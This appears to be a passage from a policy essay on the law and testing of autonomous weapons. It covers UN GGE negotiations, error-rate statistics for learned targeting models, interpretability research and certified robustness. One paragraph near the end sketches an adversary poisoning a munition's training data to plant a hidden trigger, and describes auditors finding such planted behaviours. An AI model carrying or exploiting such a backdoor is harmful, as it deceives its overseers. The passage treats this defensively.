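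These arguments are largely compatible because they concern judgments at different times. In the treaties, states did not require human judgment when a mine explodes. They did require it when someone lays the mine, and they restricted the weapon so that this judgment stays valid for longer. A fence keeps out civilians whom the minelayer did not foresee, and a mine that switches itself off cannot kill a farmer years later. The ICRC's view that an attack starts at activation fits the same pattern.

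However, this precedent may not extend to loitering munitions. States wrote the rule about placement for mines, booby traps and similar devices, and one could argue that they needed it because the ordinary meaning of "attack" did not cover placement.

A minelayer knows exactly where the explosion will happen, whereas a commander who launches a radar munition knows only the search area. But a pressure plate reacts to a child's step as it does to a soldier's, while a trained model may distinguish military radars from civilian ones with an error rate that engineers have measured. The radar munition's search also ends within hours. A commander may therefore foresee the victims better than a minelayer if the munition searches a small desert area for an hour, but may not if it searches a port for a day. The mine treaties suggest that judgment in advance can be enough, but they do not settle how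 narrow a search has to be.

The 1907 convention also has some bearing on Russia's claim that "meaningful human control" has no basis in law, because it made a weapon's legality depend partly on whether a person still controlled it. But states meant physical control over a drifting mine, not an understanding of how the weapon selects its targets.

### What states have put on record

In the GGE in 2019, states that disagree about almost everything else in this field agreed that human judgment is "essential" to ensure compliance with the law. This finding is not a treaty and binds nobody. A later agreement between a treaty's parties about its meaning does count in interpreting the treaty, but the GGE is not a meeting of the parties to Additional Protocol I. It belongs to a different convention, and its participants include the United States, which never joined the Protocol. The finding also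 leaves open when the judgment must take place and how specific it must be. Its weight is mainly political, since a state that accepted it would find it awkward to argue that its forces could do without human judgment altogether.

The December 18, 2025 draft of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) is more detailed. It states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with the law. The phrase combines "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners want.

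The draft then lists measures states should take to achieve this. A human should assess the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

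The radar munition could probably meet these terms over a desert if its model were fixed and it disabled itself at the end of its flight. The terms do not require a person to look at the particular radar. The draft does call for a human assessment, so good results alone would not be enough, but it does not specify whether that assessment can be made hours before the strike.

The draft has very little legal weight. The states provisionally accepted its wording "with the understanding that nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The list of measures uses "should", whereas the bans elsewhere in the draft use "it is prohibited". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, also reported that the chair had moved the sentence on judgment and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific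 to autonomous weapons. The sentence now looks more like something that states might agree to add than a statement of what the law already requires.

The GGE replaced this draft with a final report and adopted it by consensus on September 4, 2026. AFP reported in The Express Tribune (2026) that 128 countries agreed to it. The report carried out the group's mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but critics thought the text had become weaker. Hankyoreh 21 (2026), a South Korean news magazine, reported that it no longer included passages on human control and protection. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was less critical, saying that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but gave them enough to start negotiating.

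A statement by Türkiye shows that some references to judgment and control remained in the report. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that these references "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. The statement does not bind other states, but it shows how a state could join the consensus on the report without accepting that the words added to its obligations.

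The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, faced a related problem over a paragraph that had gone through many versions. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it implied a treaty. But "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so the chair removed the paragraph. If states had agreed on which of its contents were already binding, they could have used "shall" for those and "should" for the rest.

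The report's description of an autonomous weapon also makes it harder to say when an attack begins. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the components involved may change from one strike to the next, so it isn't always possible to tell in advance which combination is the weapon. The ICRC considers a system activated once it no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. In such a network, commanders may have trouble identifying that point, and several officers may each have switched on only a part.

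### The Review Conference of November 2026

States went into the convention's Seventh Review Conference with two proposed timetables for a new protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees proposed 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

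Neither proposal survived. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which plainly favours a treaty, describes how the wording changed during the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

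The GGE will do this in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reports. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The decision has almost no weight as a source of law, because it is procedural and sets no rules for commanders. Any state can also block the eventual text, since the group works by consensus.

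The number of states that favour a treaty depends on the question. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The headline of the campaign's November count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than JURIST's description, which includes states that were only open to negotiating one. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but such a vote doesn't commit a state to a treaty. These figures indicate wide political support, but they don't show how many states think existing law requires human judgment.

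### How unsettled the law is

A state may want a treaty because it thinks existing law permits too much, or because it thinks existing law is strict but others ignore it. The ICRC holds something of both views, and its proposed rules would partly clarify existing duties and partly add new ones. A state can therefore call for a treaty without admitting that the law now permits autonomous weapons without limits. Similarly, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did not mean that forces had previously been free to scatter them in a village.

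The argument that existing law is sufficient also has a weakness. If the law is sufficient, a treaty that only restated it should place little burden on Russia and the United States, yet ThePrint reported that both oppose a treaty. Their opposition suggests that they expect a treaty to forbid something they now consider lawful, although they may also fear that negotiators would go beyond restating the law or that a fixed text would become outdated. At the Review Conference, states argued over whether an instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". They could hardly have settled this without first agreeing on what existing law requires.

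The talks failed, but the disagreement is narrower than that might suggest. Hardly any state argues that a force may carry out an attack that no person has assessed for legality at any stage. The December draft, which the group found at least provisionally acceptable, would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. But Article 57 gives little support to a rule that a person must examine every target just before the strike, and such a rule is very hard to reconcile with the history of mines.

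Three questions remain unsettled: how much a person must know in advance, how long that person's judgment stays valid, and when a force must keep the ability to call off an attack. The US preference for "good faith human judgement and care" over "human control" is part of this dispute, since the two phrases could lead to different answers about a munition that nobody can recall. The law still constrains commanders while these questions are open, just as proportionality binds them even though states have never agreed on a figure for "excessive" civilian harm.

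On the most defensible reading of the law, a commander may judge the radar munition's attack before launch, provided they can reasonably foresee what the munition will strike and what harm that will cause. On that reading, whether a launch is lawful could depend on how good the commander's evidence about the trained model is.

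## Can testing show that a learned weapon is predictable enough?

If whether a launch is lawful can depend on the commander's evidence about a trained model, it matters how much evidence testing can produce. Engineers can often run enough trials to measure error rates of about one in a thousand, but it is much harder to show that the trials resemble the war in which an army will use the weapon.

### What a run of clean trials proves

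Suppose testers play recordings of civilian transmitters to the radar munition's model, and it wrongly matches none of them. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a model that makes occasional mistakes can pass a short test by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly calculate a 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate, which is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

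Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. To cut the radar munition's chance of a false match among 200 civilian transmitters from 18 per cent to below 1 per cent, engineers would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need about 60,000 trials without an error to confirm that rate.

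A single false match during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers would then need about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. A model that meets this standard can still fail the test. One with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. An army that does not want to reject such models has to run longer tests and allow a few errors.

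Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed how quickly the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. The two NASA researchers considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the sort of standard engineers set for aircraft controls. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

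Few people would demand one error in a billion from a weapon, however. Butler and Finelli also accept that testers can establish even extreme reliability if a system rarely receives inputs and they can test it much faster than real time. The radar munition's model is closer to that case than an aircraft's controls are, since it may classify a few hundred signals in a flight while the controls process ten or more inputs a second. If the model takes a tenth of a second per recording, testers can run 30,000 recordings in 50 minutes. Collecting those recordings and establishing the right answer for each beforehand takes far longer. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, who worked at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, similarly argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not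 in every case.

Those 50 minutes of testing also cover only the model. The munition has a sensor, a guidance system and a fuse too, and no force will fly 30,000 munitions to see how the parts work together. Even 300 test flights would be expensive, and if none ended in a wrongful strike, they would show only that the rate of wrongful strikes was below about 1 in 100 flights.

### When use differs from the tests

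The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and the weapon meets the same mix of signals in use as it did in the tests. Testers can easily get either condition wrong.

Suppose the 3,000 recordings come from only 30 boats. If the model either always recognises a given boat's radar or always misidentifies it, the testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10 per cent. Adding more recordings of the same boats would not lower it.

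Distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and conditions in use, is harder to detect. Suppose the model's error rate on familiar civilian transmitters is 1 in 1,000. A fishing fleet then buys a new radar whose pulses resemble a military set's, and the model mistakes it for the military set one time in five. If ten of the 200 transmitters in range are of the new type, the chance of at least one false match rises from 18 to about 91 per cent, even though the test results were accurate and the weapon has not changed.

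Testers can guard against this by varying the conditions, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic ones. But a weapon can do well on average and still do badly in one setting, so testers need a separate set of trials to bound the error rate in each setting. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of 20 combinations of coast, season and weather, they would need about 60,000 trials without an error. They would also have to think of the right combinations in advance, and would not have included a radar that was not yet on the market.

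Restricting the weapon to conditions that the tests covered is often more practical than extending the tests to every condition. The ICRC proposes limits on area and duration on legal grounds, but there is also a technical reason for them, because they make the test results more likely to still apply when the weapon strikes.

### The same weapon in two places

The results of using a model vary from place to place even if its error rates stay the same. For example, a force might use a weapon that searches a road for military vehicles, and strike everything its classifier flags. The classifier detects 99 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones.

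| | Road with 10 military and 10 civilian vehicles | Road with 10 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected strikes on military vehicles | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | 0.1 | 10 |
| Share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles | 1 in 100 | About half |

This classifier is 99 per cent accurate on both roads. On the quiet road, a commander could reasonably say that the attack was aimed at military vehicles. On the busy road, the commander should expect to hit one civilian vehicle for every military one, which is very hard to reconcile with the duty of distinction. Using the same weapon may therefore be lawful on one road and unlawful on the other.

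Engineers would have to reduce the rate of wrongly flagged civilian vehicles to 1 in 10,000 to make the busy road as safe as the quiet one by this measure. Testers would need about 30,000 trials with civilian vehicles, all without a wrong flag, to show that the engineers had succeeded. A commander might get the same result more easily by waiting until there was less traffic.

Legal reviewers need the error rate on civilian vehicles separately, because an overall accuracy figure may mostly reflect results on military ones. Commanders also need an estimate of the traffic where the weapon will be used, which no test range can provide. In the example, a commander who expected 100 civilian vehicles would plan for about one strike in eleven to hit a civilian vehicle. If there were actually 1,000, about one strike in two would. Much of the weapon's predictability therefore depends on intelligence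 about the area, however thoroughly engineers have tested the model.

### Driverless cars as the best case

Driverless cars are probably the best example of a learned system with evidence from a large volume of use. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 per cent fewer. By the same comparison, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kinds that people typically report to the police.

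The mileage is large enough to support such conclusions. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet with no serious crashes would have to drive about 14 million miles to show that its rate was lower, and Waymo's has driven about 19 times as far. The reduction in injury crashes still differed by city, at 65 per cent in Los Angeles and 90 per cent in San Francisco, partly because human drivers' injury crash rate was much higher in San Francisco.

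Even after all these miles, Waymo's cars failed in an ordinary situation. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Similar incidents in May had led to a pause and corrective measures, but state regulators said the cars had continued to enter construction zones.

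The crash statistics could not have predicted these incidents well. Their human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, and Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count as crashes. A system can perform very well on the measure its developers chose and still behave dangerously in a setting that the measure barely covers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles also make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles already driven.

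Waymo has several advantages that an army would lack. It tests its cars by running them in the cities where it will keep using them, and US regulators require it to report crashes. Remote staff can help a car that has trouble, and the state can halt the service after a few incidents in which nobody is hurt. An army can't build up a record of millions of strikes in peacetime, and in wartime it may discover a new kind of error only after a weapon has wrecked a boat.

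### What war adds

An enemy will try to deceive a weapon, whereas road crews do not try to deceive Waymo's cars. The 3/*n* bound describes errors on signals that arrive by chance, but an enemy who finds one signal that the model misreads can transmit it repeatedly. The enemy might make military radars resemble fishing-boat radars so that the munition ignores them, or place a decoy transmitter next to a civilian building to draw a strike and then blame the attacker.

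*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) recommends investing in red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy and look for ways to make a system fail. A good red team finds errors that random trials would probably miss. But if it finds none in a month, testers can't calculate an error rate from that, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what a real enemy would try. The result also depends on how inventive the team was and how much it knew about the model.

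Armies also have less data than a taxi company. They may have only a few recordings of the enemy's newest radar, and armed forces keep some radar settings in reserve for wartime. Civilian transmitters are far easier to record, so in peacetime testers can measure how often the munition would strike a fishing boat more accurately than how often it would miss an enemy radar. The false matches matter more for distinction, but civilians behave differently in wartime. For instance, families fleeing in a long line of trucks may resemble a military column on camera, and peacetime recordings of traffic will contain few such scenes.

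If an army retrains the model for new conditions, the earlier trials no longer show how the weapon performs. Waymo's corrective measures in May illustrate the risk of assuming that a fix has worked. Testers can quickly run the old recordings through the new version, but if they keep testing new versions until one passes, it is more likely to have passed by luck. Suppose engineers submit 20 versions in turn, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 fresh trials without an error, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. If testers reuse the same recordings, engineers may also fit the model to those recordings, perhaps without meaning to.

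Testers can compensate with longer tests and with recordings that the engineers never see. Both take time, and an army updating a weapon during a war usually has little. Frequent retraining may keep a model closer to current conditions, but it leaves less time to test each version.

### Simulation and its limits

Simulation lets testers run far more trials than they could on a range, including some too dangerous to carry out there. The GGE's draft text in March 2026 referred to testing based on "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group, objected that such tests can indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" autonomous weapons will behave, and that testers could not reliably use them to assess more complex systems.

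Testers can answer the objection about complexity fairly well. A fixed model normally gives the same signal the same score, however many calculations produce it. Testers can therefore count its errors without understanding the calculations, just as Butler and Finelli treat software as a black box and compare its outputs with the correct answers. As Ashmore argued, engineers should not give up on quantifying reliability where they can just because they cannot do it in every case. The objection is more convincing for a weapon that keeps learning in flight, or for a swarm whose members may interact in too many ways for testers to sample well.

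For a fixed model, the main difficulty is knowing whether the simulated signals resemble real ones. Testers can check this by running the same cases in simulation and on a range and comparing the results, but the number of live trials limits how much they can verify. If the munition makes no errors in 300 live trials and none in 30,000 simulated ones, the live trials alone support an error rate below 1 in 100. A claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 depends on the simulation.

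Simulated failures are also more informative than simulated successes. If the munition strikes a simulated fishing boat, engineers have a specific error to investigate. Sparing a million of them may still mean little, because the simulator's builders may have left out the new fishing-boat radar, and more trials in the same simulator will not reveal the omission. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults and choosing which live trials to run than for proving that a weapon is safe.

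### Who checks the results

The US position relies on commanders learning from tests what a weapon is likely to do, so it matters who checks the tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees operational testing and assesses whether weapons are ready for combat before they go into mass production.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. The Department of Defense stated in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of the best systems. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January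 2026. The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the armed services might use a faster acquisition route to avoid some tests. Scanlon (2026) reported the finding in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The cuts are a problem for learned weapons because somebody has to judge whether recordings are independent, whether a simulator is realistic and whether a retrained model needs new trials. Steckler argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight, and warns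 that gutting them could endanger soldiers and discourage units from adopting AI.

Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The Pentagon said this would strengthen operational security. In August, POGO, a group that monitors the US government, found that anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on the site, and it published copies. POGO argues that the removal appears to break federal laws on public reporting. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation from Hegseth.

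The Pentagon still publicises some results. In September it announced the winners of a drone competition, from whom it plans to buy about 60,000 aircraft (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that an unmanned combat aircraft successfully fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Neither a ranking of competitors nor a successful shot measures how often a weapon selects the wrong target. Even if the shot had tested target selection, a single trial without an error would put the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the error rate at 95 per cent.

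No armed force appears to have published an error rate for target selection by a learned weapon in service. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could exploit a list of the signals that fool a model. But a state could disclose how many trials it ran, in what kinds of area, and how many errors occurred, without revealing which signals caused the errors. Until states do so, outsiders have little basis for judging the claim that testing makes these weapons predictable.

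### What error rate the law allows

No treaty specifies how often a weapon may select the wrong target, but states have agreed on figures for other kinds of failure. The 1996 protocol on mines requires that no more than one in a thousand anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery still work as mines 120 days later. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this. States could in principle set a similar figure for learned weapons, but a single figure would suit them less well. A 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable on a quiet road and disastrous on a busy one, whereas a mine that has switched itself off is harmless anywhere.

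Scholars have instead proposed standards in words. Hua discusses a test from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which it must be reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. Hua considers this too weak for machine learning, because engineers may be able to train a weapon to minimise civilian harm. Hua argues that military necessity would then require the "optimal" level of predictability, not merely a reasonable one. Hua's standard would rule out a weapon that caused more civilian harm than an equally effective design. It would not settle how many enemy radars a force must be willing to miss to spare one more fishing boat, which is the choice a force makes when it sets the threshold *τ*.

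Comparing the weapon with soldiers, as Heller proposes, would give an acceptable error rate if anyone had good figures on soldiers' errors. Proportionality offers another way to set one. If the radar munition passes 200 civilian boats carrying three people each, wrongly strikes 1 in 1,000 of the boats it passes, and kills everyone aboard when it does, the expected toll is 0.6 deaths per flight. That might be excessive for destroying a minor radar but not for one that protects an entire front. The acceptable error rate would then depend on the value of the target as well as the number of civilians nearby.

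Proportionality cannot be the only test, because distinction forbids attacks on civilians however valuable the intended target is. A force that expects half its strikes to hit civilian vehicles has a problem under distinction, whatever military advantage it expects to gain. Distinction therefore seems to set a maximum error rate, though nobody has established what it is, and proportionality may require a lower rate in a particular attack.

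Commanders also have to choose between the observed error rate and the upper bound on the true rate. A weapon that makes no errors in 3,000 trials has an observed rate of zero and an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. With no errors in 30 trials, the observed rate is also zero, but the upper bound is about 1 in 10. A commander who relied on the observed rate would treat the two weapons as equally safe, which could hardly be reasonable. The law judges commanders by what they could reasonably expect, so in practice it may require a fairly large number of trials. The upper bound seems the better guide when a mistake would harm civilians, and using it would give armies a reason to test more.

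Measuring a weapon's error rate also affects how the law should treat its errors. In the US view, mere accidents do not violate the law of war. But if tests have shown that the munition will strike about one civilian transmitter in a thousand, those strikes are foreseen, and the commander should count them as expected harm. A force could try to avoid this by not measuring the rate, but that would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

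Even a low error rate can cause considerable harm if a force uses the weapon often. If the weapon wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of the civilian boats it passes, a thousand flights past 200 boats each would produce about 20 wrongful strikes. Each commander might reasonably judge that one launch was lawful, and proportionality does not require anyone to add up the harm from separate attacks. The officials who approve the weapon could add it up, because they examine the weapon's expected use as a whole. They could then make approval conditional on a maximum error rate for each type of area and on enough trials to show that the weapon stays below it.

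## Is opacity built in, and what can technical guarantees cover?

A commander can learn from test results how often a machine-learning weapon errs under the conditions that testers tried. Research on neural networks could add to those results. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model reaches its outputs, while other methods give mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour without explaining it. How much each would help depends on whether people must be able to explain how a weapon works or only foresee what it will do.

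### Explanation and foresight

*Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article on opaque weapons, treats opacity differently at different stages of a weapon's life. Commanders mainly need to foresee the weapon's effects, because proportionality concerns the harm they expect. They cannot trace a network's calculations while lives are at stake, and the article considers it enough that they reasonably understand how the weapon will behave where they use it.

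Engineers and reviewers can make more use of explanations because they have time to check whether a model has learned the right thing and can tell commanders about its weaknesses. According to the article, developers of the Patriot system had not focused enough on finding its weaknesses, so the operators who shot down two friendly aircraft did not know about those weaknesses.

Explanation also matters after a wrongful strike, because states must act to prevent violations from recurring. If the radar munition hits a fishing boat, investigators need to know why before engineers can correct every munition that carries the same model. Courts may want an explanation too, but it would help them less. In the US prosecution of Coscia, a trader whose program placed fake orders, the court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. If the program had learned to place fake orders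 by itself while maximising profit, prosecutors would have struggled to prove intent. A later explanation of the model would not have helped them much, since intent depends on what people knew beforehand.

The article's conclusion that fully opaque AI is inconsistent with states' obligations is somewhat stronger than its argument supports. The article accepts that a state that cannot find the cause of a wrongful strike can still prevent another by withdrawing the weapon. The ban on indiscriminate weapons also concerns how a weapon behaves. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could direct it at specific targets in Zagreb, and explaining how the rocket worked would not have changed that. The law is better read as requiring states to foresee how a weapon will behave, and explaining how it works is one way to do so.

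### How readable trained models have become

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each of which produces a number that later neurons use. For years most researchers thought single neurons were largely unreadable. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts to represent than neurons. If so, opacity would result from how networks learn.

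Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this explanation was wrong. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable. Using better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

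The result on image models may matter more for weapons, which often classify images or signals. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, InceptionV1. Cammarata changed the design using techniques developed to help deep networks learn, but kept the size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that opacity results partly from design choices, and that a state could require a more readable design.

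Other work broadly supports Cammarata. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can trace a language model's computations using about as few neurons as artificial features, which many had used instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron responds both to text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output.

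However, readable parts do not make a whole model predictable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether each would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95 per cent accurate when the alternative was random text. That is impressive for plain-language descriptions, but an error rate of 1 in 20 on single neurons is much higher than the 1 in 1,000 that testers can establish for a whole model by counting its mistakes.

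The number of neurons involved is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron outputs in part of one model while raising its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word or word fragment fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to about 22 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. People would therefore have more to read in a larger model, even if each neuron were clear. A radar classifier could be far smaller than any of these models, so this objection is weaker for the munition than for a weapon built on a large general-purpose model.

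Researchers can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose numbers are still random. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Tigges and colleagues included comparisons with random directions in the network, but a legal reviewer would need to ask for such checks every time.

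Most of this evidence comes from language models on fairly ordinary text, but the legal difficulty is how a weapon behaves in unusual conditions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research began partly as an attempt to foresee problems in situations nobody had expected. There are some signs that it can help. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. An enemy who tampered with the munition's training data might plant such a behaviour, for example by making one rare pulse pattern always score as a target. Random trials would almost never include that pattern, but an auditor might find the neuron that responds to it.

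These results weaken the claim that opacity is permanent, but they do not yet give a commander a forecast good enough to replace testing. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a model used in a weapon. For now, interpretability could mainly help reviewers decide what else to test, such as civilian signals that share a feature the model relies on.

### Certified robustness

A network's answer can flip when its input changes so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An enemy could use this to make a fishing boat's signal register as a military radar. Certified robustness is a guarantee that, for a given input, no change below a certain size can flip the answer, whatever method the enemy uses.

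The most widely applicable version is randomized smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest guarantee possible without knowing more about the model. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The probability of the most common answer, A, is *pA*, and that of the runner-up, B, is *pB*.

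Suppose an enemy changes the input by a distance *d*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its numbers. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d* in one direction. The proof uses nothing about the model except *pA* and *pB*, so it must allow for the arrangement of answers in which A loses ground fastest. Cohen and colleagues show that this arrangement has straight boundaries at right angles to the enemy's change. Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse. Measured in units of *σ* along the direction of the change, A occupies everything up to Φ⁻¹(*pA*), and B occupies the far end. After the change, the probability of A has fallen to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*), and the probability of B has risen to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/*σ*). A stays ahead as long as

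Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ* > Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/*σ*.

Solving for *d* shows that the answer cannot change if *d* is less than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Suppose the radar munition receives each signal as 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and engineers set *σ* to 0.5. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a fishing boat's signal come out as "civilian" and 1 per cent as "enemy radar", then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. An enemy could alter all 1,000 numbers by 0.036 each without changing the smoothed model's answer.

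The same radius does not cover some very simple changes. Suppose the signal consists of 100 ones, where there is a pulse, and 900 zeros. If an enemy delays it so that the pulses fall on different positions, 100 ones become zeros and 100 zeros become ones. The distance is √200, or about 14, far outside the radius, although an engineer would see the same signal arriving slightly late. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover shifts and rotations. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work that extends smoothing to such transformations, but engineers have to specify each kind of change before they can certify against it.

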